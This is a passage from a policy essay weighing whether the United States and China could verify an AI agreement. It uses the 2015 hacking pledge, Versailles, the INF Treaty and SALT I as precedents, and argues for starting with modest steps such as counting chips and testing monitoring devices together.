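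The 2015 promise on hacking is more relevant because China did accept it. The security company FireEye found that Chinese hacking of American companies had fallen, though the decline began about a year before the agreement. By late 2018, a senior NSA official had said publicly that China had broken the promise, and American prosecutors had charged two men with stealing companies' secrets in association with the Ministry of State Security. China rejected the charges. This history gives Dodge and Hochberg fair grounds for distrust. But the agreement had no inspections, declarations or agreed penalty, so it is a better argument against relying on promises than against verified limits.

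Dodge and Hochberg compare China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union. The German case was mainly a failure to respond. The Allies withdrew their inspectors in 1927, and when Hitler openly announced rearmament in 1935, they did little more than protest. The Soviet Union's record is mixed. It built the Krasnoyarsk radar in violation of the ABM Treaty, but under the INF Treaty it destroyed 1,846 missiles in front of American inspectors, more than twice as many as the United States destroyed.

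Their point that China is behind can also support an agreement. If China badly wants to slow the United States, it has a reason to comply, because the United States would speed up again if the agreement collapsed. But this holds only if China thinks American agencies would probably catch a violation. Otherwise, it could expect to cheat and keep advancing while the United States remained slowed.

The two papers therefore disagree less directly than their titles suggest. Shih and colleagues ask how the countries could check each other and acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity, but they don't establish that Beijing would comply. Dodge and Hochberg make a reasonable case for assuming that China will cheat if it can, and any verifier should start from that assumption, but they don't show that a large violation would go unnoticed. Chinese planners have grounds for a similar assumption about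 the United States, which secretly used the UN's monitoring equipment in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi army.

### Building a bigger lead first

Some Americans who distrust Beijing would rather extend the US lead in AI and negotiate later from a stronger position. Dodge and Hochberg come close to this view. They write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, but they reject arms control altogether. Bessent combines talks with competition. After Shenzhen, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

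The INF Treaty offers some support for waiting. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. They had resumed talks by 1985, and in 1987 Moscow agreed to abolish the whole category of missiles. A new Soviet leader who wanted to spend less on weapons probably mattered at least as much as the NATO deployment.

SALT I did not restrict missiles with several warheads that could strike separate targets. The United States had begun deploying them in 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested any, and Washington protected that lead by leaving them unrestricted. The lead lasted only a few years. The Soviet Union soon built its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads, and by SALT II the United States was trying to limit them. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the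 consequences.

Which case AI resembles depends on how long the US lead lasts. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy with a license, because China wanted to build up its own supply. If that effort succeeds, the United States will have less to offer in exchange for inspections, and its records of the chips China owns will be poorer.

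Delay would also make violations harder to find, because as algorithms improve, a forbidden training run needs a smaller site. And if the American lead grew large enough to look permanent, Daley's reasoning suggests that the United States would lose interest in negotiating at all. It would make more sense to begin now with the steps that require the fewest concessions from the leader, such as defining an incident, testing monitoring devices together and agreeing on how to count chips. None of these would require an American laboratory to slow down.
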